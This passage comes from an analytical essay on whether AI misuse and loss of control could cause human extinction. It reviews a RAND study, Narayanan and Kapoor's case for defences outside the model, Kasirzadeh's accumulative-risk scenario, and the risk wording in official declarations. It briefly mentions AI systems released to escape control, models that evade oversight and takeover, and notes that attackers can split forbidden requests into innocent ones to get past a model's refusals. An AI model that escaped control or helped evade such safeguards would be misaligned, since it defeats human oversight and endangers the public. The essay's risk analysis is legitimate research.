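These requirements describe a machine, but most of them apply to a human attacker too. A person can already have the aim. He would still need helpers, and would have to deceive most of them, since they would be among the victims. He would also have to survive his own attack and continue it while the economy that supplied him collapsed. He could have an AI system carry out the attack, but the system would then have to meet the last three requirements itself.

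RAND also concluded that extinction by any of the three routes was implausible unless some actor intended it. If that is right, extinction by these routes would be malicious use if a person intended it and loss of control if an AI system did. This supports putting at least a small class of malicious use with existential risk. That class would be much narrower than "AI-assisted biological weapons", because most people who might want such a weapon don't want extinction.

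The findings don't cover a permanent collapse that leaves survivors, which would also be an existential catastrophe. The report acknowledges that survivors would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, and that an attacker might combine several methods. It is therefore a better guide to how hard it would be to cause extinction than to the fifth premise as a whole.

A comment on *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a LessWrong post replying to the study, argues that loss of control would make extinction much easier. An AI system that ruled a population could order some people to kill others and would not need to hurry. That seems right for a system that already has such power, but gaining it is the hard step. A malicious person could contribute to that step by deliberately releasing an AI system designed to escape control, which may be the most direct link between malicious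 use and extinction.

### Defences outside the model

The fourth premise, that defences fail, depends on which defences are meant. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the main protection against malicious use can't be inside the AI model, because the model usually lacks the context that makes a request harmful. A phishing attack involves finding a target, collecting public information about them and writing a persuasive email. None of these steps is malicious in itself, and a request for the email doesn't show whether it is for phishing or marketing. Defences outside the model, such as email filters, safer browsers and staff training, work no matter who or what wrote the message.

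To defend against biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on purchases of materials and screening of orders. They accept that terrorists will probably find some use for language models, but say this makes bioterrorism no more an AI risk than an internet risk. That goes too far as a claim about causes, because if AI doubled the chance of an attack, half of the resulting risk would be due to AI, wherever the best defence was. Their argument is stronger as advice about remedies, because screening also stops attackers who don't use AI.

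Their doubts about model safeguards need some qualification, since GPT-6 Astra refused most disguised requests for forbidden hacking help. But a test of forbidden requests doesn't measure what happens when an attacker splits the work into innocent requests.

They also oppose "nonproliferation", or restricting powerful AI to a few organisations. They argue that it is hard to enforce, concentrates power and creates single points of failure, so that one leaked model could undo it. They prefer resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Resilience would weaken both the fourth and fifth premises, since food reserves and repairable power grids prevent deaths and help survivors. Vermeer, who takes extinction more seriously, also recommends measures that would help with or without AI, such as fewer nuclear weapons and better surveillance for pandemics.

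In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that their argument about AI's slow effect on jobs does not apply to malicious use. A company may take years to reorganise around a new tool, but an attacker can use it immediately. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk during the transition, and call the American government's record on resilience underwhelming.

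Much of the disagreement is about whether society would get a second chance. Kapoor and Narayanan note that after early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, engineers improved browsers, operating systems and the process for repairing flaws. Learning from disasters works when most of society survives the first one. It would work less well for a highly lethal pandemic and could not work for an existential catastrophe. However, some of the measures Kapoor and Narayanan prefer, such as DNA screening, could start now, without waiting for an attack. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, so their case for resilience doesn't cover a state weapons programme that can buy what it needs without outside checks.

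### Disinformation and slow collapse

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes how disinformation might contribute to existential risk gradually. It distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive existential risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. An accumulative one comes from many smaller disruptions that weaken society "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

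Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights have been getting worse for years. AI-driven cyberattacks then trigger a collapse by cutting off electricity on three continents, and financial markets crash. Deepfakes and propaganda have already made people distrust one another and their governments, so efforts to restore order fail. Riots spread, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and countries are too busy with their own crises to cooperate.

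Disinformation fits parts of this definition better than others. It can plausibly weaken a society's response to a crisis, at least when the response depends on public cooperation. There is less evidence that its effects accumulate. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, only about 15% of the AI's effect on opinions remained after five to ten months. If somebody had one such conversation a year, each adding 13 points, and 15% of the accumulated effect survived until the next, the total shift would level off at about 15 points, only slightly more than after the first conversation.

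Daily conversations might have a much larger effect, and other kinds of damage may not fade. A local newspaper that closes because nobody trusts it won't automatically reopen when trust returns. The experiments also don't measure trust in institutions.

The last part of the definition, unrecoverable collapse, raises the same problem as the fifth premise. To the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19. The pandemic does show how quickly trouble spreads, but not that recovery becomes impossible, and the same connections also carried vaccines and money. Her weaker version, "accumulative AI catastrophic risk", is easier to defend.

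A second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic, and proposes monitoring for signs that society is approaching a critical threshold. She leaves locating the thresholds to other work. Until somebody finds one, it will be hard to distinguish a society close to collapse from one in temporary difficulty.

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord, who treats a catastrophe as "a single decisive event", not a combination of events that is bad in total. By that standard, years of disinformation could not themselves be an existential catastrophe, though they might lead to one. Narayanan and Kapoor share Kasirzadeh's concern with gradual harm but think such harm is unlikely to be existential. They also worry more about ordinary companies pursuing their interests than about cyberattackers.

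*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) offers what may be a better category, the risk factor. It examines how existing kinds of AI could affect existential risks from other sources. Under this approach, disinformation could be a risk factor because it makes a nuclear crisis harder to settle or a pandemic harder to contain. Its importance would then depend on how much it changed those dangers, not on whether it could end civilisation by itself.

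### Does the extreme case distract from present harm?

Some critics think talk of extinction is itself harmful. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public debates risk, quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords warned against letting exaggerated fears for human existence distract policymakers. It also argues that the existential framing suits wealthy countries and can downplay suffering already happening in the global South.

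Malicious use falls on both sides of this dispute. The near-term dangers that concerned the Lords included malicious uses such as cyberattacks, terrorist content, disinformation and images of child sexual abuse. An engineered pandemic would also be malicious use, but it belongs with the extreme scenarios. A single budget for "malicious use" could therefore put too much into pandemic defence and too little into helping fraud victims, or the reverse.

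Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint with three preregistered online experiments. They showed 10,800 people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The participants were from the United States and the United Kingdom, according to DIZH. They were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. The catastrophic headlines made them more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harm.

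This is good evidence against a simple version of the complaint, in which one fear pushes out another in a person's mind, but much weaker evidence about institutions. A newspaper reader can worry about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee with ten hearing days has to divide them between topics. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes the same limit. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can leave documented harms less visible.

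*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the political version of this argument, that talk of existential risk makes politicians concentrate on the future and distracts them from current harms. It finds the claim largely unsupported, since attention to immediate AI problems has not fallen and has sometimes grown. That is useful evidence, but attention to present harms might have grown faster without the debate about existential risk. The EU code's four specified risks do not include discrimination, which shows why critics remain suspicious, but there is no evidence that the drafters would have included it if catastrophic risk had not been under discussion.

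Specialists may see a less sharp choice than the public debate suggests. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts chose, from 24 kinds of AI risk, the three that most concerned them over the five years to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), centralised power (23.5%), and disinformation and influence (22.1%). An even spread would have given each risk 12.5%. Malicious use was thus a leading concern even over a short period, although about three quarters of the experts left weapons and cyberattacks out of their top three.

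### "Catastrophic" and "existential" in official texts

International texts use the two words for different dangers.

| Text | Gravest description | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | "Catastrophic" harm | Deliberate or unintentional harm from the most capable models |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | "Severe" risks | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade oversight |
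| UN summary of a Security Council debate, 2025 | "Existential threat to humanity" | Misuse or weaponisation of AI, especially by the military |
| *International AI Safety Report*, February 2026 | Human extinction | Loss of control, with experts divided on whether it is plausible |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | None | The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear |
| UN scientific panel, July 2026 | "Catastrophic outcomes" | Harm by novices; lack of reliable control over autonomous systems |

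Two of the six texts use no word stronger than "catastrophic", and both apply it to deliberate harm as well as to problems of control. Two others use stronger language, but only the summary of the Security Council debate connects malicious use with a threat to humanity's existence, though its emphasis is on military use.

Scientific caution explains some of this. The UN panel found that the conditions in which private groups could cause a pandemic remain poorly understood, so it had no basis for saying whether humanity would survive one. But caution alone does not explain why the *International AI Safety Report* discusses extinction under loss of control, where much of the evidence came from laboratory experiments. The focus of the existing literature probably matters more. Kasirzadeh notes that researchers have usually linked existential risk from AI to superintelligent systems, and a literature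 review reports the disputes it finds.

The need for agreement fits the pattern better. Bengio's writers and a UN press officer could choose their own wording, and only their texts mention extinction or an existential threat. The declarations and the panel's report needed broad agreement. Six texts are too few to prove much, though, and the need for agreement doesn't explain why "catastrophic" at Bletchley became "severe" at Seoul. The two groups of governments were about the same size, and the Seoul group did not even include China.

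Political acceptability may explain changes over time. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some of the least sensible voices became prominent in 2023 and 2024, using language that resembled religion or science fiction. He thinks this made a backlash inevitable, and that by 2025–2026 AI's opportunities were driving many political decisions. The shift between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits fits his account, although his company has an interest in how governments discuss its products.

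Campaigners have also found the word "extinction" unhelpful. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that people become more concerned when they hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Their results concern public engagement, so they are only indirect evidence of why a diplomat would avoid a word.

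Another, simpler explanation is that officials don't need the word "existential" for malicious use. They can justify safeguards against a pandemic by the deaths it would cause, and a claim about extinction would give opponents something extra to dispute. The *International AI Safety Report* comes close to including permanence in its definition of loss of control, whereas somebody has to argue separately that the harm from malicious use would be permanent.

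Negotiating drafts could help show which explanation is right. If ministers at Seoul began with "catastrophic" and one delegation insisted on "severe", they probably chose "severe" to reach agreement. If the first draft already said "severe", the drafters may have wanted a word that companies could turn into a testable threshold.
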